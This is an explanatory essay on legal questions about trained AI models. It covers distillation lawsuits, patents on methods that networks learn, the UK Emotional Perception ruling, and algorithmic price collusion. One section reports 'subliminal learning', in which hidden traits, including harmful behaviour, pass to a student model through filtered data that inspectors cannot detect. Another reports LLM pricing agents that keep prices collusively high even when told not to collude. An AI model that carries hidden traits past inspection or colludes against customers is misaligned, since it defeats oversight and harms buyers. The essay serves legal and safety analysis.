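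across many prompts. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's answers and not its probabilities. It can collect many answers and train the student to predict them, using the usual loss $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$. On average, that loss equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other.

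A competitor could copy the bank's two-weight loan model with two applications if the bank's website told applicants their probability of approval. Suppose the competitor submits one application from the northern district and gets 0.4, then one from elsewhere and gets 0.8. It can then calculate the bank's weights, $b = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and $w = \ln(0.4/0.6) - b \approx -1.79$. The copy includes the loan officers' prejudice, and the competitor made it without seeing the bank's code, weights or files.

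Copying a large language model would take far more queries, and the student's weights wouldn't normally match the teacher's. Very different weights can produce similar answers, and the student can even have a different architecture, so comparing the two sets of weights may not reveal the copying.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

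In April 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy took up the complaint, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. It promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those entities accountable, but its memorandum didn't make distillation illegal.

### Which laws reach distillation

Copyright gives the developer of a teacher model very little protection against a student trained on its answers. The student's developer copies the answers but not the teacher's code or weights. American courts recognize copyright only in works with a human author, so the teacher's developer probably doesn't own copyright in the answers. Ross Intelligence, by contrast, lost to Thomson Reuters over headnotes that human editors had written. If the teacher's answers reproduce a novel, any copyright claim would belong to the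 novelist rather than the teacher's developer.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It clearly covers the theft of secret weights. Distillation is harder to classify because the US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering, and studying a product's answers looks much like that. But the Act also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret, so a developer would have a stronger case against someone who used fraudulent accounts.

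The developer would still have to say what its trade secret was, since it already gives the model's answers to customers. It could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could get each quote for free. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's competitor was collecting parts of a secret database, while a distiller collects answers that the model generates on request. A court would have to decide whether a model's general ability can also be a trade secret.

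Contract terms are the most direct protection, because a developer can forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. US copyright law overrides some state-law claims that duplicate it, but a ruling in March 2026 suggests that claims based on such terms can survive. Reddit had sued Anthropic for breach of contract and other state-law wrongs, alleging that it scraped Reddit's site to train Claude. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal judge held that copyright law didn't displace these claims and sent the case back to a state court. She didn't decide whether Anthropic had broken any contract. The same reasoning could help Anthropic bring contract claims against companies that distill Claude.

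However, a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a customer publishes a million of Claude's answers and another company trains on them, that company may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. It is also difficult to sue a developer in another country.

Distillation also has a defence similar to the one for clean-room software, since the student reproduces what the teacher does without copying how its developer built it. Distillation can produce smaller models that are cheaper to run, and competition lowers prices. Developers that trained on other people's books and code are poorly placed to argue that learning from published text is theft. The comparison with a clean room is weaker when a distiller uses fake accounts. Compaq could study an IBM computer it had bought, whereas a distiller needs the developer's servers to produce every answer.

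### Traits that pass through filtered data

Distillation can also transfer behavior that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student only on outputs in the right numerical format, which never mentioned owls. The student started as the same model as the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

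The researchers then used a teacher they had trained to write insecure code. That training had also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output before training a student on it. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of innocuous questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

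The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, so it probably doesn't come from a hidden meaning in the numbers that any model could read. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are the base weights plus a small change $\Delta$, which makes it love owls. The student starts at the base weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \Delta$, where $g$ is the slope of the output with respect to each weight. If training penalizes half the squared difference, one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

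$$\eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)\,g.$$

The part of this step that points along $\Delta$ is proportional to $\eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)^2$, which can't be negative. Even if the input has nothing to do with owls, copying the teacher's output either moves the student toward the change that made the teacher favor owls or has no effect in that direction. With a different base model, the student's slopes differ from the teacher's, and this is no longer guaranteed. The calculation holds only for small changes and doesn't predict how strong the trait will be.

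Researchers disagree about how general the effect is in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students only sometimes inherit the trait, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT models, but outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains it there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes customers' models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA, which suggests that LoRA isn't the whole explanation.

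A regulator's inspector could read every line of such training data and find only numbers. Suppose a bank's supplier fine-tunes a model on prejudiced loan decisions, uses it to generate harmless-looking data, and trains another copy of the same base model on that data. The second model might still learn the prejudice, even if the supplier deleted every reference to ethnicity and district. Nobody has shown this happening with lending, but a rule that required only a clean dataset would miss it.

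A more useful rule would require developers to record which model generated their data and which base model that model was built on, and to test the student for unwanted behavior. The risk of such behavior is probably higher when a developer distills its own models, which is the ordinary and lawful use of the method, than when a company distills a competitor's model into a different base. A student with a different base can still learn anything visible in the answers.

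## Patented methods inside a trained model

Copyright doesn't cover methods, but a patent can. A method patent lists the steps of the method in its claims, and a company infringes a claim only if it performs every step. The claim doesn't cover the result, so if someone patents a way of removing noise from recordings, a competitor may remove the same noise in another way. Patent lawyers call this designing around the patent.

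Direct infringement requires neither copying nor knowledge, so a patent, unlike copyright, binds even an engineer who invents the method independently. The US patent law firm Oblon's article *Is 35 U.S.C. § 295 The Key To The AI Black Box?* (2018) gives the example of a medical AI that discovers a patented way to reach a diagnosis and uses it without the developer or the user knowing. Their ignorance would not be a defence, but it could affect the damages, which US courts can triple when infringement is willful.

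Automatic search can rediscover patented inventions. Oblon cites a 2010 article in which the computer scientist John Koza counted at least 29 cases of AI duplicating expired patents or infringing existing ones. Koza worked with genetic programming, which produces designs engineers can read, such as circuits, and in some projects he set out to match patented inventions. A neural network's method is much harder to compare with a patent, so infringement could go unnoticed.

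No court has yet found infringement by a method that a network learned unprompted. Vesala and Ballardini, in *AI and IPR Infringement*, wrote that courts did not appear to have decided the issue, and that still seems to be true in early December 2026. Recent suits against AI companies concern features that people designed. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports a suit over five patents. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes another over attention, a component that engineers build into a model's architecture. More cases may follow. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three patent suits against cloud companies since May, according to Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*

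### Two networks that remove the same noise

Suppose a patent claims a way of removing noise from a recording in three steps: turning the signal into frequencies, removing the weak ones, and turning the rest back into a signal. The method is decades old, so nobody could patent it now, but it makes a simple example.

For example, the four-sample recording (9, −1, −7, −1) is the sum of a slow wave, (1, 0, −1, 0), with strength 8, and a fast wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), with strength 1. If "weak" means a strength below 2, the method removes the fast wave and leaves (8, 0, −8, 0).

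One network has learned to do this. A unit in its first layer takes half the first sample minus half the third, which gives the slow wave's strength, $\frac{1}{2}(9+7) = 8$. Another unit adds and subtracts the samples in turn and divides by four, which gives the fast wave's strength, $\frac{1}{4}(9+1-7+1) = 1$. The next layer changes each positive strength $z$ to

$$f(z) = 3\max(0,\,z-2) - 2\max(0,\,z-3)$$

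and treats negative strengths in the same way with the signs reversed. This function is 0 for strengths up to 2 and equals $z$ from 3 upwards, so the 8 stays and the 1 disappears. The last layer multiplies each wave by its new strength and adds them up, giving (8, 0, −8, 0).

A different network has learned several typical clean signals, including (8, 0, −8, 0) and (0, 8, 0, −8), and holds them in its weights. It calculates the squared distance from the recording to each one, gets 4 for the first and 260 for the second, and outputs the nearest, which is again (8, 0, −8, 0).

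The frequency network performs all three claimed steps. An objection that it only multiplies matrices and sets negative numbers to zero would also defeat the patent against a hand-written program for the same method, since that program does only arithmetic too. The exact wording of the claim matters more. If the claim required a "fast Fourier transform", a particular shortcut for calculating frequencies, the network wouldn't literally infringe, because it doesn't use that shortcut. A larger network might spread each frequency across many units, and a court would then have to decide whether it had turned the signal into frequencies at all.

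The pattern-matching network never calculates a frequency, so it performs none of the claimed steps. Anyone may run it without literally infringing the claim, even though both networks clean this recording identically.

An outsider could tell these two networks apart by making the fast wave stronger. At strength 4 the recording becomes (12, −4, −4, −4). The frequency network returns it unchanged, because both waves are now above the threshold, while the pattern-matching network still returns (8, 0, −8, 0). An unchanged output is good circumstantial evidence that a network uses frequencies, but not proof, since another network might respond to the threshold without using them. Researchers who have the weights can sometimes work out which algorithm a small network runs.

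If a recording contains no weak frequencies, the frequency network removes nothing and doesn't perform the second step. That wouldn't excuse its owner for recordings on which it does perform that step. Infringement is harder to prove when a system keeps learning after its release. Jones Day's *Catch Me If You Can* points out that such a system might infringe only briefly before its method changes again. The patent owner would need old copies of the weights, which the developer may not have kept.

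### When a different step is close enough

A patent owner can also rely on the doctrine of equivalents, which extends a claim to close substitutes for its steps. US courts often ask whether the substitute does substantially the same thing, in substantially the same way, with the same result. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), the Supreme Court required judges to make this comparison separately for each element of the claim, so they can't ignore a step that has no counterpart.

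The pattern-matching network would probably not infringe under this doctrine either. It achieves the same result in a different way, and nothing in it corresponds to turning the signal into frequencies. The doctrine would be more useful against a variant of the frequency network. Suppose training had produced waves of slightly irregular shape because they fitted the recordings better than pure frequencies did. If the network still measured each wave's strength, removed the weak ones and added up the rest, every claimed step would have a close counterpart. The patent owner would then have a good case, unless it had given up such variants to get the claim granted.

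Vesala and Ballardini consider a network trained on pictures from before and after a patented sharpening process. They argue that if the network consistently produces the same results as the process, it might infringe by equivalence, and that this would be hard to deny if the patented method were the only way to get those results. But matching results are not enough to establish equivalence, because two networks can agree on every familiar recording, as in the denoising example, and still use different steps. If a court treated them as equivalent because their results matched, a method patent would cover the result, whatever steps produced it.

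A patent owner can reasonably object that the inventor had to publish the method to get the patent, and that a competitor can now train a network on the method's outputs without having to think of an alternative. But if the competitor runs the patented process to make those outputs, it infringes before training starts. Vesala and Ballardini doubt that Europe's exception for experiments would help, because the competitor would be using the method to develop another process and not just to study it. A competitor that gets its sharpened pictures from a licensed user would avoid this problem, and if its network then learns different steps, the patent owner has probably lost nothing the patent entitled it to.

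### Developer, host and user

Only a person or company that performs a method directly infringes a method claim. The host performs the three steps if customers send recordings to its servers, but customers perform them if they download the weights and run the frequency network themselves. British law exempts private, non-commercial use, but US law has no general exemption of that kind.

The developer may also have performed the method while making the network. Once the network has learned the claimed steps, it performs them on every further training or test recording. But if the training and testing took place in a country where the owner has no patent, and the developer then only supplies the weights, the developer doesn't directly infringe.

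A developer can still be liable for inducing its customers to infringe, but under US law only if it knew about the patent and the infringement or was willfully blind to them. According to Oblon, willful blindness means that the developer believed there was a high probability of infringement and deliberately avoided finding out. A developer with no idea how its network removes noise would seldom meet that test. An open-weight developer may therefore be safer from patent claims than a company that hosts the same model, whereas in *Getty* the downloads exposed Stability AI to a copyright claim.

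Sometimes no single party performs the whole method. A phone app might turn the recording into frequencies and send them to a server that does the rest. Blank Rome's *Infringement Issues in Artificial Intelligence Patents* advises patent owners that they should preferably show that a single entity performs every step. But in *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that a company can be responsible for its customers' steps if it makes them a condition of the service and decides how or when customers perform them. A host that requires customers to use its app would probably meet this test.

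Jones Day describes a case in which one company develops a system, another owns it, a third operates it and a fourth trains it. The firm says the law doesn't make clear which of them is the infringer. If a patent claim covers only computation, the operator is the obvious candidate, but that company may know the least about how the network works.

### Computation in another country

The host could also move its servers abroad. In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), a case about BlackBerry emails that passed through a relay in Canada, the Federal Circuit held that a company uses a method within the United States only if every step takes place there. A host could therefore run the frequency network in Canada and send clean recordings to American customers without directly infringing the US method claim. The patent owner could sue in Canada only if it also had a Canadian patent.

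Congress had already closed this gap for manufacturers, who could otherwise run a patented chemical process abroad and ship the chemical to the United States. Section 271(g) of the US Patent Act makes it an infringement to import a product made by a process with a US patent into the country, or to sell or use it there.

Housey Pharmaceuticals tried to apply this section to information. It had patents on methods of screening substances to find those that inhibit or activate a protein, and it accused the drug company Bayer of using them. According to FindLaw's *Research Method Patents*, Housey argued that Bayer infringed both by selling a drug that the screening had identified and by bringing the knowledge gained from the screening into the United States.

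The Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* on August 22, 2003, that section 271(g) covered neither the information produced by a patented method nor a drug identified with it. The section applies only to physical goods that someone has manufactured, according to FindLaw's *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharms., Inc* (2003). Information isn't a physical product, and the patented process had identified the drug but hadn't made it. Ropes & Gray's *Bayer v Housey Patent Protection for Research Development* (2003) explains that a patent owner therefore can't stop others from selling a drug they discovered with information from running the patented method abroad. The same reasoning would apply if a network abroad had used a patented method to identify the drug.

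Law Journal Newsletters (2003) warned that companies might avoid licences by running patented processes abroad and sending the resulting information back. A hosted AI model makes this easy, since customers already send data to a remote computer and get data in return. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of articles made by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that digital transmissions are not articles.

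Germany may give patent owners more protection. Its Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that encoded video data can be the direct product of a patented process, which suggests that a cleaned recording might be one too. In 2016 the court refused to treat the findings of a genetic test the same way.

### Would section 295 solve the black-box problem?

A patent owner normally has to prove infringement, which is difficult if nobody can see what steps a network performs. Oblon proposes using section 295 of the US Patent Act, which can shift the burden of proof to the accused company. The owner must show a substantial likelihood that the company made a product by the patented process, and must have made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out which process the company used. The court then presumes infringement unless the company proves otherwise.

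Oblon suggests that a patent owner could meet the first condition with circumstantial evidence, such as evidence that no other process would be economical, and the second by trying to get the training data. The firm also points out that section 295 is not limited to foreign manufacturers or to chemicals.

But section 295 applies only to cases about "a product which is made from a process patented in the United States". Congress passed it together with section 271(g) in 1988, using almost the same words, so a court would very probably follow *Bayer v. Housey* and exclude information from the products it covers. Oblon's article does not discuss that case. A cleaned recording, a diagnosis and a credit score are all information, so section 295 wouldn't shift the burden of proof for the methods that produced them.

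Shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer could help a patent holder when a network controls a factory. Suppose a patent covers making a plastic by heating the ingredients in three stages, and a network that controls a reactor learns to heat them that way. Because the plastic is a physical product, the manufacturer might have to prove that it used another process. But the reactor's temperature records would show how the ingredients were heated, so nobody would need to understand the network.

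Congress could extend section 295 to information, but its rationale applies poorly to trained networks. The Federal Circuit has explained that the accused company is in a far better position than the patent owner to know how it made the product. A chemical company knows its own process, but a developer may have a network's weights without knowing which steps they perform. Oblon admits that tracing those steps is cumbersome but argues that the developer still has the training history and the best access. That may justify making the developer run tests, but a developer that ran them honestly and got no clear answer would still lose under the presumption.

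Vesala and Ballardini suggest that European courts could shift the burden of proof to the developer when a network's results are identical to those of the patented method. The developer could then offer evidence that the design, the training or the results differ. Shifting the burden would be fairer if the court first required tests on unusual inputs, like the recording with the stronger fast wave. Otherwise the owner of the pattern-matching network would have to mount a defense merely because the network cleans ordinary recordings well.

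The usual exchange of evidence in a US lawsuit may be more useful than either proposal. A patent owner can demand the weights and have its own experts test them, but it must first file a complaint that shows infringement is plausible without relying on them. Some owners avoid the problem by claiming more than the algorithm. IBM sued the property website Zillow over seven patents on AI algorithms for estimating property values. Kashani, Ding and Patel (2023) drew on that case in *Protecting Artificial Intelligence Inventions* to recommend also claiming ancillary features of an AI system, which a competitor's product is more likely to reveal.

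### Emotional Perception

The UK Supreme Court has considered whether a trained network is a computer program, in a patent case. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that recommends music. One network learns from descriptions of a song's mood and another from properties such as tone and speed. Training adjusts the second network until songs with similar moods get similar outputs. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application because British law excludes "a program for a computer … as such" from patents.

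In November 2023 the High Court held that the trained network wasn't a program. According to Bird & Bird's *Patentability of Artificial Neural Networks to be decided by UK Supreme Court*, the court contrasted it with traditional programs, which generally consist of "if … then" statements designed by a programmer. The judge, Sir Anthony Mann, accepted that people had written a program to run the training, but considered it only a subsidiary part of the invention. The finished network applied weights that came from training rather than from a programmer. He also reasoned that a network built as a physical circuit doesn't run a program, so a software version that does the same thing doesn't run one either.

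Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours* criticized the idea that programming stops when a person stops giving instructions. The programmer defines the problem and the training method. The automatic adjustment of the weights is part of an algorithm that a computer executes. The Court of Appeal reversed Mann's decision in 2024, treating the weights as instructions.

On February 11, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed that a network is a program, though it allowed the company's appeal for another reason. It defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way, and held that a network's weights, connections and other settings together form such a set. The court also drew the opposite conclusion from Mann's comparison with hardware. According to IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers* (2026), the network is still a program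 even if a manufacturer fixes its weights permanently in a circuit, and the law has no reason to distinguish instructions created by a computer from those created by a person. The network is also a program even if people can't foresee its results. CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* quotes the judges' remark that much of the usefulness of computers comes from producing results beyond human abilities.

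Emotional Perception won because the exclusion of computer programs from patents covers only programs "as such", and its claims also involved computer hardware. The official summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) calls this hardware requirement a "very low hurdle". The judges sent the application back to the patent office to decide whether the invention was new and inventive enough, counting only features that contribute to its technical character.

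The patent office's examiner then rejected the application again. GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues* reports that the examiner didn't consider recommending music that people find more useful to be a technical achievement. Without those features, the claim described little more than computers, a database and a network connection, which already existed. A hearing officer had also refused the application by October 2, 2026, when World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* reported the company's objections.

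The ruling weakens one possible defence in Britain, that a trained network can't perform a patented method because nobody wrote instructions for it. It doesn't settle when a network infringes someone else's patent. Even if the weights are instructions regardless of who or what created them, the patent owner still has to prove what those instructions do. Both denoising networks, for example, are programs under the Supreme Court's definition, but only the frequency network performs the claimed steps.

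## Price coordination learned without an agreement

Companies break the main rule against price fixing only if they deal with each other in some way, whereas a company can infringe a patent without knowing the patent exists. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. European Union law forbids agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never reach an agreement.

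Neither rule forbids high prices as such. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner can see the other's sign and expects the other to match any price cut within the hour, which would leave both with less profit, so both keep their prices high without discussing them. Economists call this tacit collusion, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that it is generally lawful in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

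This leniency is practical, since courts could hardly order a station owner to ignore a rival's price sign. Economists have also thought that people seldom manage to collude tacitly, especially when there are more than two sellers. The gap in cartel law predates training, but training may make it much easier to use.

### An agreement carried out in code

David Topkins worked for a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. Between September 2013 and January 2014, he discussed prices with competing sellers and agreed on what to charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015). They carried out the agreement with commercial pricing software, which collected competitors' prices and applied rules that each seller had set. The department said Topkins and the others had written code to make the software follow the agreed prices. He pleaded guilty, and prosecutors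 recommended a fine of $20,000 on sales of $575,000.

The offence was the agreement. The code was useful evidence, but the sellers would have been just as guilty if they had typed in the prices by hand. If each seller had instead bought a system that learned by itself to keep poster prices high, customers might have paid the same amount, but prosecutors would have found no discussions and no code that referred to a competitor's consent.

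### Sellers that learn to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would come to coordinate prices without an agreement. In its basic market, two sellers offer similar products to 100 customers, each of whom buys one product or neither. Each unit costs $1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is $1.47, and each seller earns $22.29 per period at that price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 per period on each.

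When both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.92, either can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 earns about $41 that period, $7 more than if it had cooperated, while the other earns $20. But if the other then charges the competitive price for even one period, and the first seller has to do the same, the first seller loses over $11 compared with cooperating, which is more than it gained.

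Each seller in the experiment used Q-learning, a basic form of training on rewards. The program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run profit it expects from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

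$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the weight it gives to future profit, and $\alpha$ sets how fast new results replace old ones. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. Nobody tells it to cooperate, and the two programs can't communicate except through their prices.

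Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by comparing the average profit per seller, $\bar\pi$, with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

A value of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Two sellers reached 0.85 on average, or about $32 each in the example. Three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. Early experiments with people had almost never found tacit collusion among four sellers, although in some later ones people colluded about as much as these programs.

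The programs might have earned high profits only because they hadn't learned that a price cut would be profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both had settled on $1.78, the other program responded by dropping its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they couldn't retaliate against a price cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. The programs had learned to answer price cuts with cuts of their own, the same threat that keeps the two petrol stations from undercutting each other.

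### How far the result carries over to real markets

The programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before then, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. $\Delta$ then recovered nearly to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, but only in some runs.

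The result is also fragile. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep trying enough random prices, and that collusion can break down when programs move from training to a market. The survey also found little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. A company whose program lost money this way would presumably replace it.

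Other critics doubt that the programs collude at all. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes got high prices from programs that had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish anyone. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues agreed that those prices were not collusion. But they said the prices came from a mechanical way of exploring, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. The forced price cuts are evidence that the programs in their own experiment did. Customers pay the high price either way, but the distinction matters legally because a ban on learned punishment would not cover a program that overcharges by mistake.

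### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without 850,000 periods of practice because its developer has already trained it on a huge amount of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set the two sellers' prices for 300 periods. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer.

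The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One set included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. The other included a reminder that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales volume, and profits averaged $28.62, a $\Delta$ of 0.55. A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking about antitrust law. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel if it helped them set prices, and its answer was no.

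To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 such trials, the models raised their prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The notes therefore influence the price, but the evidence that the models punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. Even with the more profitable instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, a seller cut its own by only about one cent in the next period. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war. GPT-4 may have kept prices high partly because it tended to keep a price that was working.

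In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and got a $\Delta$ of 0.43, so a much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level.

Competitors in a real market may use models from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four developers, running each combination 20 times. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods. The table compares the earlier experiments with the markets in which every seller used the same model.

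| Pricing system | Number of sellers | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 2 | 0.85 |
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, told about undercutting (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Lee) | 4 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Lee) | 4 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash (Lee) | 4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano (Lee) | 4 | none |

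The GPT-5 nano sellers didn't compete either. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, and they lost too many customers to profit from the increase. Their customers were therefore worse off than under a cartel, but $\Delta$ doesn't show this because it measures profit.

Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened with the highest price, and the others settled a few cents below it. After that, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, and it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A law that punished whoever raised the price would therefore penalize the Gemini seller but not the sellers that profited most.

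A company might try to prevent this by forbidding collusion in the model's instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested that approach in a market where sellers choose how much of each product to supply and can collude by dividing the products between them. According to Lee's summary, the written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the models did.

All the markets in these experiments are simple. The number of sellers rarely changes, every seller sees every price, and no customer haggles. The experiments show that language models can reach high prices without an agreement, but they don't show how often this happens in real shops.

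### Petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) gives the increases as 9–28%, and adds that existing data can't show which features of the algorithms or markets cause such effects.

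This pattern fits learned coordination well. It is hard to explain if the software merely helps each station estimate demand, since a station that adopted it alone should then have gained too. But the researchers couldn't see how the software worked, and they had to infer when a station had adopted it from sudden changes in its pricing. The software might have contained a written rule to match the station across the road, which would require no training. Software can also raise prices just by being fast. Lee cites research on online retailers which found that all sellers end up charging more when some can change prices faster than others.

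Pricing software may benefit customers in other ways. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports some evidence that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn.

### RealPage and software that pools data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 and 2023 renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that they had used the software to collude. The US government, joined by several states, sued in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them.

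This differs from the experiments because the landlords shared a supplier and knew it was pooling their data. A court can look for an agreement in their contracts and in what RealPage told them, regardless of what the algorithm learned. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts, and the Court held that agencies which knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

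No court has decided whether RealPage and the landlords broke the law. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with the renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The landlord LivCor separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

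The Justice Department announced its own proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It bars the software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and lets RealPage train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The age limit stops landlords from learning each other's current rents through the software. It may do less to stop a model from learning that landlords earn more when none of them cuts rents, since that pattern can still be present in year-old leases. RealPage argues that the settlement also ends the states' claims, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

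California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to housing and took effect in December 2025. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents by following software that collects and analyzes information from several landlords, including by training an algorithm on it. RealPage sued to block the New York law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

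Neither law would help much against sellers whose systems learn separately. If two Californian shops each ask the same chatbot for prices and show it their competitor's public price list, they may well be using a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion. Two New York landlords who each train a model only on their own records would be outside that state's law, even if both models learned to keep rents high.

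### Testing the pricing system

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspect's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of the industry. There, an investigator can force a price cut and watch the response, which isn't possible with a human manager. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed treating a pricing algorithm as collusive if it uses rewards and punishments to keep prices high, even without an agreement.

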